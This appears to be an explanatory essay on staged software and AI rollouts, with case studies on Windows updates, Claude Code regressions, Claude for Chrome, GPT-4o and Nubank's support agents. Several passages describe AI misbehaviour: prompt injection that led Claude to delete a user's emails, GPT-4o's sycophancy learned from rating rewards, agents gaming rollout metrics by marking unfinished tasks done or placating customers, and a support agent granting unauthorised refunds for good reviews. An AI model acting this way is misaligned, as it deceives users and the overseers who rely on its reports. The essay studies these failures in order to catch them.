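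Microsoft also lengthened the last round of testing. According to its log of the build, the October 2018 update reached Release Preview, the final ring of Insiders, on the same day it went to the public, so it had no bake time there. Microsoft's *Releasing the May 2019 Update to the Release Preview ring* (2019) announced the next update's arrival in that ring on 8 April, and *How to get the Windows 10 May 2019 Update* (2019) announced its public release on 21 May. Microsoft therefore kept its promise of a longer final test, with 43 days in the ring. A longer wait would not have been enough in 2018, because some of the reports were already months old.

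Another change made the first public users less typical on purpose. Microsoft's *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) says that the company had begun to use machine learning to choose which devices got an update first. The model picked devices likely to have a good experience, and Microsoft withheld the update from devices with known problems.

This reduces early harm but makes the early results look better than the later ones will be. Suppose the model considers 90% of devices safe, and an update fails on 0.1% of those and 5% of the others. Engineers would see a failure rate of 0.1% for most of the rollout, then a rate 50 times as high on the last tenth. When they reach those devices, they need to restart the comparison and widen the rollout slowly again.

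Microsoft also offers an update first to "seekers", people who click a button to check for it. Seekers may be more likely than others to have rearranged their folders. If so, the 0.01% overstates how many ordinary users would have been affected. Volunteers can make a release look worse than it is, as well as better. Microsoft began with seekers again when it resumed the release on 13 November 2018 (Microsoft, *Resuming the rollout of the Windows 10 October 2018 Update*, 2018).

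### Three changes to Claude Code

In March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
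| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed to describe a vague and inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Neither staff use nor automated evaluations reproduced the problems.

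Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to freeze. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks and much shorter waits. Customers could raise the setting themselves, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic restored high effort after customers said they would rather wait.

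The second change is close to the invented example. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that Claude can see why it made each edit. When a user resumes a session after more than an hour, the stored copy of the conversation has expired and the model must process all of it again, which takes a lot of computation. To reduce that work, Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when the session resumed. Instead, the program cleared it again on every later turn, and Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had started. Users noticed that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool.

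The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and dogfooding. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, changed how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff didn't see it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

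Anthropic called these idle sessions a "corner case", but some customers return to them often. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) wrote that he frequently leaves a session for an hour, and often for a day or longer, before returning to it. He had 11 idle sessions open after closing dozens more, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. He is one unusually heavy user, and Anthropic has not published the share of sessions that people resume, but his habits show how much a customer's use of a product can differ from what its developer expects.

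The third change was an instruction that Claude write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in most final answers. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and saw no regression in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. One drop among many evaluations is modest evidence, particularly since Anthropic had found that differences in computing resources alone can change a score by several points. But removing the instruction had little downside, so Anthropic was right not to wait for more evidence.

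A user's records can show problems that staff use misses. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to start editing without first researching the problem. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's post does not confirm all of her claims. An operator can compute the same kind of measure for a canary, such as the number of files the agent reads per edit.

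### Whether the promised controls would have worked

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and restrict instructions meant for one model to that model. For any change that might make Claude less capable, it promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", another name for bake time.

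Giving staff the public version removes one difference between them and customers, but they would still use the program differently. Staff who rarely resume sessions are unlikely to find a bug that affects resumed sessions. A gradual rollout to customers is more likely to expose such bugs because it includes the ways customers use the program, provided the company tracks a metric that worsens when the answers do.

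Anthropic does not seem to have published how it has applied these controls since April. InfoQ reports one user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after the announced reversal. The user and Anthropic could both be right, because the phrases the user complained about, such as "short and concise", differ from the 25-word and 100-word limits that Anthropic said it had removed. The user wrote a program to counteract the remaining instructions and said it improved the results, but that does not show whether Anthropic kept its promise.

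### Claude for Chrome and the missing attackers

Staff and volunteers do some of what customers do, but attackers may be almost absent from a product's first months and arrive only when it has enough users to be worth attacking.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of its paid plans, a browser extension that let Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or an e-mail so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. In one Anthropic test, an e-mail claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's e-mails without asking.

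Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports 123 test cases across 29 kinds of attack. In a mode where Claude took most steps without asking, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On four browser-specific attacks, such as ones using form fields that people cannot see, the safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero.

Anthropic looked for trusted testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and it advised them to keep the extension away from financial, legal and medical sites. These precautions were sensible, but they also meant that testers visited fewer of the sites thieves would target.

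Suppose 100 million people browse the web in some country, and an attacker plants hidden instructions on a page that a million of them visit:

| | Pilot | Wide release |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the agent | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Agent users among the page's visitors | 10 | 100,000 |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 11.2% | 1% |
| Victims | About 1 | 1,000 |

An attacker has little reason to write the attack during the pilot. After the wide release it gains a thousand victims, even though the defences are 11 times as good. In the formula, the share of pages that contain an attack rises with the number of users. The failure rate on those pages may also rise, because attackers can install the extension themselves and try different wordings until one works.

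An uneventful pilot is therefore weak evidence that an agent resists attacks. If the testers met 20 hostile pages and none of the attacks worked, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A pilot is far better at showing what ordinary people ask the agent to do and where it blocks harmless requests.

Anthropic relied on simulated attacks to judge how far it could widen access to the extension, which it opened to all Max subscribers in November 2025. By then, it had built an automated attacker that tried and combined known techniques, with 100 attempts in each test environment. With the improved safeguards, 1.4% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of four models, succeeded. Anthropic said that even a 1% rate was a "meaningful risk" and that human security researchers still found more creative attacks than automated systems did.

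In 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that every paid plan would have access. No attack in the pilot's test succeeded against the newest models, so Anthropic replaced the test with stronger attacks from professional testers. On the new test, 16.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025, compared with 1.4% for the same model on the November test. The two tests differed in more than the attacks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the success rate depends at least as much on who writes the attacks as on the defences.

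Anthropic reported that, with its 2026 safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all of which it judged low in severity. At that rate, 100,000 encounters with attacks would still produce 300 successful ones. In the same announcement, Anthropic made automatic approval of actions the default, with a separate program checking each action before it runs, so it widened the agent's reach and its permissions at the same time.

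### Choosing the first users, and correcting for them

The most direct remedy for cohort bias is to pick the first customers at random. On average, a random 1% of customers resume sessions as often as all customers do. But these people never agreed to test anything, and they may not report what goes wrong. Volunteers do report problems. Insiders described the deleted files months early, and Anthropic credited users who sent specific examples with helping it find and fix its three faults. An operator can use volunteers to find problems first, then a random group to estimate how common they are.

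Microsoft (2026) is ending gradual feature releases in its Beta channel for Insiders, so everyone there who installs an update will get the features announced with it. In its Experimental channel, Insiders will turn features on themselves with flags. This is clearer for these volunteers, but those who choose a feature in Experimental probably like it more than others would. Beta will also no longer offer a natural control group of Insiders on the same version without the feature.

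A stratified ring takes a set number of users from each category, so that it includes enough users from small categories to measure. Suppose 2% of the online shop's 20,000 daily support conversations are in French, and a new agent gets 20% of them wrong, compared with 2% of the English ones. A random 1% canary would include only about four French conversations a day. If the shop instead chose 50 French conversations and 150 English ones, it would see about ten French failures a day, enough to notice the problem quickly.

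The raw failure rate in this ring would be 6.5%, which is too high because the ring contains too much French. The shop corrects this by weighting each category by its share of all conversations:

0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 2% = 2.4%

Weighting can also correct results from staff. In the first example, 1,000 staff sessions would include 20 resumed ones, of which about ten would fail. Multiplying that 50% failure rate by the 30% of customer sessions that are resumed gives the right answer, 15%. But with only 20 resumed sessions, the margin of error on that 15% is about 7 percentage points either way. Weighting also assumes that resumed sessions fail equally often for staff and customers, and an experiment that runs only on staff machines can make those rates differ.

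Liles and Mauceri describe the simpler precaution of comparing each build with the last one that the same audience received. This prevents engineers from mistaking a difference between Insiders and the public for a change in quality, but it does not show how well the build will work for the public.

Stratifying and weighting require someone to name the categories beforehand. For Claude Code, someone would have had to think of "sessions idle for over an hour" as a category. Windows has too many categories to cover. Microsoft counted 16 million combinations of hardware and drivers on its 700 million devices, or about 44 devices per combination. A random 1% of devices would miss about 65% of the combinations, even if the devices were spread evenly among them.

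An operator can simulate some of the situations missing from early use. Before every release, a script could start a session, leave it idle for over an hour, and resume it. The shop could also pay testers to write hostile messages and send them to the new agent alongside real conversations, with the payment system set to reject any resulting refunds. It would need new attacks each time before giving the agent to more customers, since an agent that resists old attacks may fail against new ones.

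## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the choice of rollout metrics

Even an operator that chooses its first users well can measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on a small number of users, who liked it. Two days after releasing it to everyone, the company decided to withdraw it because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy.

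### From the test to the rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested each update. Engineers ran offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of questions, and separate safety evaluations. Expert staff talked with the model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version. It compared the groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage of ChatGPT.

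The offline evaluations of the April update looked good, and so did the A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that staff called the winning version HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off.

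Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The testers had only an impression to weigh against favourable metrics, and OpenAI relied on the metrics when it released the update.

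| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

The new prompt reduced the flattery while engineers prepared the rollback, but its effect was limited because a prompt changes a model's behaviour less than training does. OpenAI says the rollback took a day because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Facebook, by comparison, could turn off a feature worldwide in about 15 seconds.

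A slower rollout would probably have limited the harm, but only if OpenAI had looked beyond its usual metrics. Users complained as soon as they got the update. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so holding the rollout at 5% over the weekend would still have exposed millions of people, enough to produce the same complaints. But OpenAI's ratings would presumably have looked as good at 5% as they had in the A/B test.

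The rollback also restored a version with the same fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to an update from late March, known as GG, because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GG was probably also the control in the A/B test. If so, the test could show that HH flattered people more than GG did, but not that both flattered them too much.

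### Why the ratings went up

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

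The company then used the same kind of rating to judge the result. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings makes a model more flattering, and this looks like an improvement in an A/B test that counts their ratings.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their plans, and 200 of the plans are bad. People give a thumbs-up to 80% of the answers that approve of their plan and 50% of those that criticise it. Both versions approve all the good plans:

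| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans criticised | 150 | 50 |
| Bad plans approved | 50 | 150 |
| Thumbs-up rate | 75.5% | 78.5% |

The new version gives three times as much bad advice, but its rating rises by three points. A larger test would only make the operator more confident in the wrong conclusion that the new version is better.

Experiments support the assumption that people prefer flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. People who talked to the sycophantic one were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. This suggests that counting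 returning users, as OpenAI did, has the same weakness as counting thumbs-up ratings, though the study measured only people's intentions straight after the chat, not what they later did.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change would help if users grow tired of praise, which Google's method of comparing long-exposure and one-day groups could reveal, but it would not help with users who stay happy with bad advice.

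### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's second post promised these changes to its release process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as hallucination, deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when the A/B results look good.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- Hands-on testing will count for more in the final decision.
- Engineers will improve the offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add tests for sycophancy.
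- Staff will better evaluate whether models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published principles for how they should behave.
- The company will announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on an outage. He thought the company's biggest mistake was putting the metrics ahead of the vibe checks. The first change on the list addresses that mistake most directly, for the same reasons that favour human approval when a gate has no suitable measurement. The new tests also matter because they give testers evidence to point to.

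By August, OpenAI had such a measurement. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored a random sample of answers from early A/B tests of GPT-5 for sycophancy. Compared with GPT-4o, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, and it doesn't say whether the same program scored the training answers and the live ones. If so, GPT-5 may partly have learned to get good scores from that program.

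Many users disliked the result. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), they complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their previous rapport, and Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for paying users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Some people who miss a friendly chatbot are right about what is good for them, and OpenAI now lets customers choose a personality. But the company had a commercial reason to prefer the metric it had wrongly relied on in April.

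Averages also hide harm to small groups. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't be blamed on HH in particular, because it was fully available for only a few days. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if all of them switched from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the overall rating would fall by only 0.07 points, so operators have to look for such cases separately. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced sets of tests for this kind of harm, including one for emotional reliance.

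### When a failure looks like an answer

A web server that fails usually returns an error code, but an agent can have a semantic failure, in which the software works correctly but gives a fluent, polite answer that is wrong.

SAN's *Is the AI hangover finally happening, or is something else going on?* recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after flying. The airline's policy required approval before the flight, and the chatbot linked to the page that said so. On the day it took place, the conversation would have counted as a success by any ordinary metric. The mistake was discovered when the airline refused the claim.

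Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. In 14.5% of the serious AI incidents they studied in depth, the main symptom was an invalid output that the service returned without an error. People reported 38.3% of all the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services, and monitors caught the rest. The AI incidents also took about 70% longer to resolve on average. Invalid outputs explain only part of these gaps, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview and their monitoring was immature.

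A delay before failures appear can make a staged rollout useless. Suppose the online shop's new agent tells 2% of the customers it serves the wrong return deadline, and they find out three weeks later. Nothing looks wrong at first, so the shop expands the rollout from 1% to 10%, 50% and 100% on successive days. By the end of the third week, the agent has misinformed about 7,400 people. If the shop had stayed at 1% for those three weeks, the agent would have misinformed 84. The bake time has to be longer than the delay, or the shop needs a metric that reveals the mistake sooner.

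### Comparing the metrics for an agent

An operator can judge a metric by how quickly it gives a result, how closely it follows what customers need (its validity), and how easily an agent or its developers could improve the score without helping anyone:

| Metric | Speed | Validity | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Minutes | Low if the agent reports it, higher if another system confirms the result | Easy: the agent marks unfinished tasks as done |
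| Human takeover | Minutes | Medium: misses confident mistakes | Easy: the agent makes staff harder to reach |
| Reopened cases | Days to weeks | Good for unsolved problems, but misses customers who give up | Medium: the agent logs returning customers as new cases |
| Reversed actions | Days to months | Good for mistakes that somebody notices | Hard, unless the agent can prevent reversals |
| Complaints | Hours to months | Good for finding new faults, poor for estimating how common they are | Medium: the agent placates customers with refunds |
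| Audited samples | Days | Best, if reviewers check the facts as well as the conversation | Hard, if the operator picks cases at random |
| Scores from a second model | Minutes | Depends on how well the scores match human audits | Medium, or easy if the agent trains on the scores |

The refund problem may already have occurred. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, a summary of a CNBC report, mentions a customer service agent that granted unauthorised refunds to get positive reviews. Customers would be unlikely to complain about getting money they weren't owed, but the refunds would show up in the shop's payment records. Refunds per conversation is therefore a good guardrail metric, a measure that must not get worse during a rollout, whatever the change was meant to improve.

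KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* (2026) reports that over 90% of nearly 20,000 reviews mentioning AI were negative. The reviews came from the Better Business Bureau (BBB), which collects consumer complaints in North America. This doesn't mean that AI fails 90% of customers, because satisfied customers have little reason to write to the BBB or to mention that AI helped them. Complaints are more useful for comparing two versions of an AI system, provided the operator assigns customers at random and both groups find it equally easy to complain.

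An operator that looks harder for failures will find more of them. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* describes a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, commissioned by Sinch, which sells communications software. Of those surveyed, 74% had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing AI agent. Among firms that considered their safeguards fully mature, the figure was 81%. Sinch's explanation is that these firms notice failures sooner, which is plausible, but they may also have deployed more agents or riskier ones. An operator should therefore audit the old version as closely as the new one, because otherwise the new one can look worse only because it is checked more closely.

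No metric in the table is both fast and hard to game, so an operator needs several. The operator can use a fast one, such as human takeover, to stop a rollout within an hour, and slower ones, such as audits and reversed actions, to decide whether to widen it. At least one metric should not be used to train the agent or write its prompts. OpenAI's testers were its only independent check on flattery.

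### Nubank's support agents

Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe a working set of metrics at Nubank, a Brazilian online bank with more than 100 million customers. Nubank releases a new version of an agent to 1–5% of traffic and watches four measures:

- self-service rate, the share of requests resolved without a human
- transactional net promoter score (tNPS), from a survey straight after the conversation that asks how likely the customer is to recommend the service
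- escalation rate, the share of conversations passed to a human
- error rate

Before a version reaches customers, other language models score its conversations for particular mistakes, such as failing to collect a full delivery address. For the agent that answers questions about missing bank cards, the team used these scores to drop unpromising versions, then launched each of the others at 1% and increased its share.

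The paper reports A/B tests of five agents, with changes in percentage points:

| Agent | Change in tNPS | Change in self-service rate | tNPS compared with expert staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |

Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent can raise its tNPS by passing difficult customers to staff and keeping the easy ones. Tracking the self-service rate too guards against this. Four of the five agents improved on both measures, so they didn't earn better ratings by handing over more work. Gupta and colleagues attribute the fifth agent's fall to temporary failures of requests to the model.

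The comparison with staff is less reliable. Staff get the cases that the agents pass on, which are probably harder, so the true gap may be wider than the table shows. The improvement in card delivery reflects both better prompts and wider permissions, and the test measured their combined effect. Nubank's first version of the agent could only search help articles and transfer customers to staff, while later versions could track a delivery and order a replacement card.

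A survey taken right after the conversation has some of the weakness of a thumbs-up rating. A customer may give full marks to an agent that promises a card by Friday, and learn only on Monday that the promise was wrong. Comparing old conversations with delivery records would catch this. Nubank's judges cover one part of the problem by checking whether the agent looked up the delivery data properly.

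The judges are useful but imperfect. Three analysts labelled a set of conversations, and their majority verdict served as the right answer. The final judges matched it between 73% and 89% of the time on the four checks with reported results. For one check, a judge with a short handwritten prompt was right 69% of the time, while always giving the more common verdict would have been right 78% of the time. After a program rewrote the prompt using the analysts' explanations, accuracy rose to 89%. A judge that hasn't been tested against human labels could easily be less accurate than one that always gives the same verdict. Human reviewers can miss errors too. In tests of GPT-5's factual accuracy, OpenAI's grading model agreed with them 75% of the time, and the company found on inspection that the model tended to catch more errors than they did.

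Versions of the card agent that failed fewer of the judges' checks also earned higher tNPS from customers. This supports Nubank's use of the judges to choose versions, but there were only about ten versions, and the paper can't show how customers would have rated the ones the judges rejected.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Nubank can learn a lot from 1% of its traffic because it has so many customers. Most operators have far fewer. Suppose a company's agent handles 200 tasks a day, and the company splits them evenly between an old version that fails 1% of the time and a new one that fails 2%. The number of tasks that each version needs is approximately:

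n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 tasks for each version. At 100 tasks a day each, that takes 23 days. The time depends heavily on how large a difference the company wants to detect:

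| Failure rate, old and new | Tasks per version | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 280 | 3 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 23 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 | 77 |

An even split exposes half of all tasks to the new version. If the company limits the new version to 5%, or ten tasks a day, it needs about 1,600 tasks from that version, which take more than five months to collect. If failures take up to two weeks to appear, the company has to add two weeks to each of these periods. A 3% drop like the one Anthropic eventually found in Claude Code's evaluations could go unnoticed for a long time in live use.

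The calculation also assumes that somebody knows which tasks failed. Checking all 4,600 tasks in the even split by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 380 hours. The company could use a second model as the judge, but the judge's mistakes would make the difference between the versions harder to detect. If it judged 89% of successful tasks and 89% of failed tasks correctly, it would flag 11.8% of the old version's tasks and 12.6% of the new one's, and most of the flags would be false alarms. Detecting a gap that small would take about 27,500 tasks for each version, or nine months.

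A small operator can still use its early rings to catch large faults, and can watch events that happen more often than failures. If staff normally have to take over on 10% of the agent's tasks, the operator can detect a rise to 15% with only about 680 tasks per version, which it can collect in a week. A rise in takeovers is a weaker sign of trouble than a confirmed failure, but it comes early enough to act on.

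A judge can also help people decide what to read. Of the shop's 20,000 daily conversations, 2% of which go wrong, the same judge would flag about 2,500, and 14% of those would be real failures. Staff who read 100 flagged conversations would find about 14 mistakes, compared with two in 100 chosen at random. They would also need to read some conversations that the judge passed, because those would include the roughly 44 failures a day that it misses.

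## Shadow mode and dry runs for operations, support and clinical systems

Even a 1% canary exposes some customers to a version that may be faulty. In shadow mode, an operator gathers part of the evidence earlier by running the new version on real inputs and recording its outputs without acting on them. Engineers tested web services this way long before AI agents existed, and hospitals use the same method, called a "silent trial", to test medical AI.

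### Copying live traffic

To prepare a new chat service for 70 million users in 2008, Facebook engineers ran a "dark launch" (Facebook, 2008). Ordinary Facebook pages connected to the chat servers, checked which friends were online and simulated sending messages, but showed nothing on the screen. Before anyone saw the feature, the engineers fixed the faults that this traffic revealed.

In many web services, the router now sends each request to both the current version and the new one. It returns the current version's answer to the customer and discards or stores the new version's answer. Emissary-ingress' *Traffic shadowing*, the documentation for one such router, suggests giving the new version a test database so that it can save records without changing the real ones.

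At 1% of traffic, the online shop needed three hours to have a good chance of seeing a rare fault in its new search page. If it copies all its traffic to the page instead, it needs under two minutes, and no customer sees a failure. But the shop won't learn whether customers like the new page, because none of them see it.

### How an agent runs in shadow

Suppose staff at the shop decide every refund, and the shop wants to know whether its support agent could do it. It could run the agent in shadow like this:

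1. The agent gets each customer's message when the staff do. If it ran a week later, it might see that a missing parcel had since arrived.
2. The agent looks up orders and policies with credentials that allow it to read but not to change anything.
3. When the agent tries to send a reply or issue a refund, the software blocks the call and records the text or amount.
4. A member of staff handles the case without seeing the agent's output, since they might otherwise copy it.
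5. The software compares the two records, and reviewers read the cases that differ.

The software also has to send the agent a response to a blocked call. If it returns an error, the agent may look for another way to pay the customer, which it wouldn't do in live use. If it reports success, the agent continues normally but may become confused when it checks the order and finds no refund.

A dry run checks a single action and reports what it would change, without carrying it out. For example, a payment system can check a proposed $40 refund without moving any money. Dry runs are most useful for actions with wide effects. A dry run of a price-list edit might show that it would change 12,000 prices when the agent meant to change 12.

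The shop can also let the agent write drafts, which staff send, correct or replace.

| | What reaches the customer | What it tests well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The staff member's reply | Judgement on the full mix of real cases | No customer responds to the agent |
| Dry run | Nothing yet | Wrong targets and amounts | Can't show whether the action is a good idea |
| Draft | The agent's reply, if staff accept it | How customers respond to the agent | Staff may approve without reading carefully |

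### After the first difference

Suppose a customer writes that a mug arrived broken. The staff member asks for a photo, but the agent running in shadow mode would have refunded $15 immediately. The customer then replies to the staff member with a photo, so nobody can know how they would have responded to the refund.

The shop could end the comparison there and lose the rest of the run. It could instead show the agent the real conversation so far at each step and ask for the next one, which scores every step but never tests how the agent handles the results of its own choices. Or it could have another language model write the customer's replies, but then the result depends on how realistic those replies are.

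If the agent agrees with the human with probability a at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that a run of n steps never leaves the human's path is aⁿ:

| Agreement at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

If an agent agrees with the human 95% of the time at each step, a 20-step run stays on the human's path 36% of the time, and the agent follows that path for about 12 steps on average. Keeping 90% of such runs on the path requires 99.5% agreement at each step. The missing evidence is mostly about later steps, which tend to matter most because a support agent usually looks things up at the start of a run and pays out at the end.

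In practice, disagreements probably cluster in difficult cases. Suppose 90% of runs are easy, with 99% agreement at each step, and the other 10% are hard, with 59% agreement. Average agreement is still 95%, but about 74% of 20-step runs now stay on the human's path. Nearly all of those runs are easy, so the shop has many complete runs to study but hardly any evidence about the hard cases.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a minor mistake early in a run can lead to actions with serious effects. If the shop moves the agent back to the human's path after every step, the agent never has to recover from such a mistake.

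### When the human is wrong

Agreement with a human, or with the current system, doesn't prove that the agent is right. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a small model trained on a larger model's decisions about which home-care workers to contact. The two models made the same decision in 803 of 880 cases, or 91%. A professional scheduler then reviewed all 77 disagreements without knowing which model had made which decision, and sided with the small model in 48 of them. Counting every disagreement as the small model's mistake would have given 77 mistakes instead of 29.

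The scheduler also reviewed 115 cases in which the models agreed. By the scheduler's judgement, the small model's false-approval rate was 27.3% and the larger one's was 19.9%. These rates imply far more wrong approvals than the 77 disagreements could contain, so both models must often have approved a worker the scheduler would have left out. Comparing the models only with each other would not have shown this. However, the paper relied on one scheduler, and it notes that people generally contact fewer workers than the models do, even when all the workers are suitable.

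Agreement with a written standard can also be misleading. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics where a language model advised clinicians in 2024. The model's treatment guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%.

One remedy is to grade the humans too. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes a test in which ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits. For each visit, they saw diagnoses and orders from one of two models or from the real clinician, without knowing which. They marked every item they disagreed with and added any that were missing. The shop could likewise have reviewers grade a mix of staff and agent refund decisions without knowing who made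 each one, which would give it an error rate for both.

### Operations agents: read-only first

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, review AI systems that help engineers find and fix faults in online services. They recommend widening such a system's authority in this order:

| Stage | What the agent does | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
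| Replay | Works on records of past incidents | The records were made with hindsight |
| Sandbox | Uses tools and makes repairs in a test system | Test faults may be simpler than real ones |
| Shadow mode | Investigates live incidents without changing anything | Evidence that its repairs would work |
| Canary | Makes a few reversible changes in production | Evidence about actions outside those limits |

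They argue that only repeated evidence from shadow mode and canaries justifies letting an agent act without approval, and then only within fixed limits. They also want engineers to be able to reverse the promotion. If the agent starts proposing more unsupported actions, or the monitoring data it relies on changes, it should return to shadow mode until it passes new tests.

Few systems have got that far. Of the 22 that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only give advice. Six, including RCAgent, which works within Alibaba Cloud's systems, choose their own queries but can't change anything. Only two, Nissist and STRATUS, can change a service. Nissist was tested in a study with 20 engineers and five incidents, and STRATUS in simulated environments. There is no controlled evidence from production for either. The recommended path is sensible, but these systems have not yet tested it from start to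 finish.

The review's strongest production evidence comes from Narya, an older system that predicts machine failures and chooses from a limited set of preventive actions. Its developers compared outcomes in production over 15 months. The limited set made it easier to measure whether each action helped.

The review also shows why an operator should compare more than final answers. On OpenRCA 2.0, a set of 500 test incidents, agents named the right service in 76.0% of cases, reached it by a verified chain of causes in 61.5%, and found the complete set of root causes in only 20.7%. A shadow test that checked only the named service would greatly overstate their performance.

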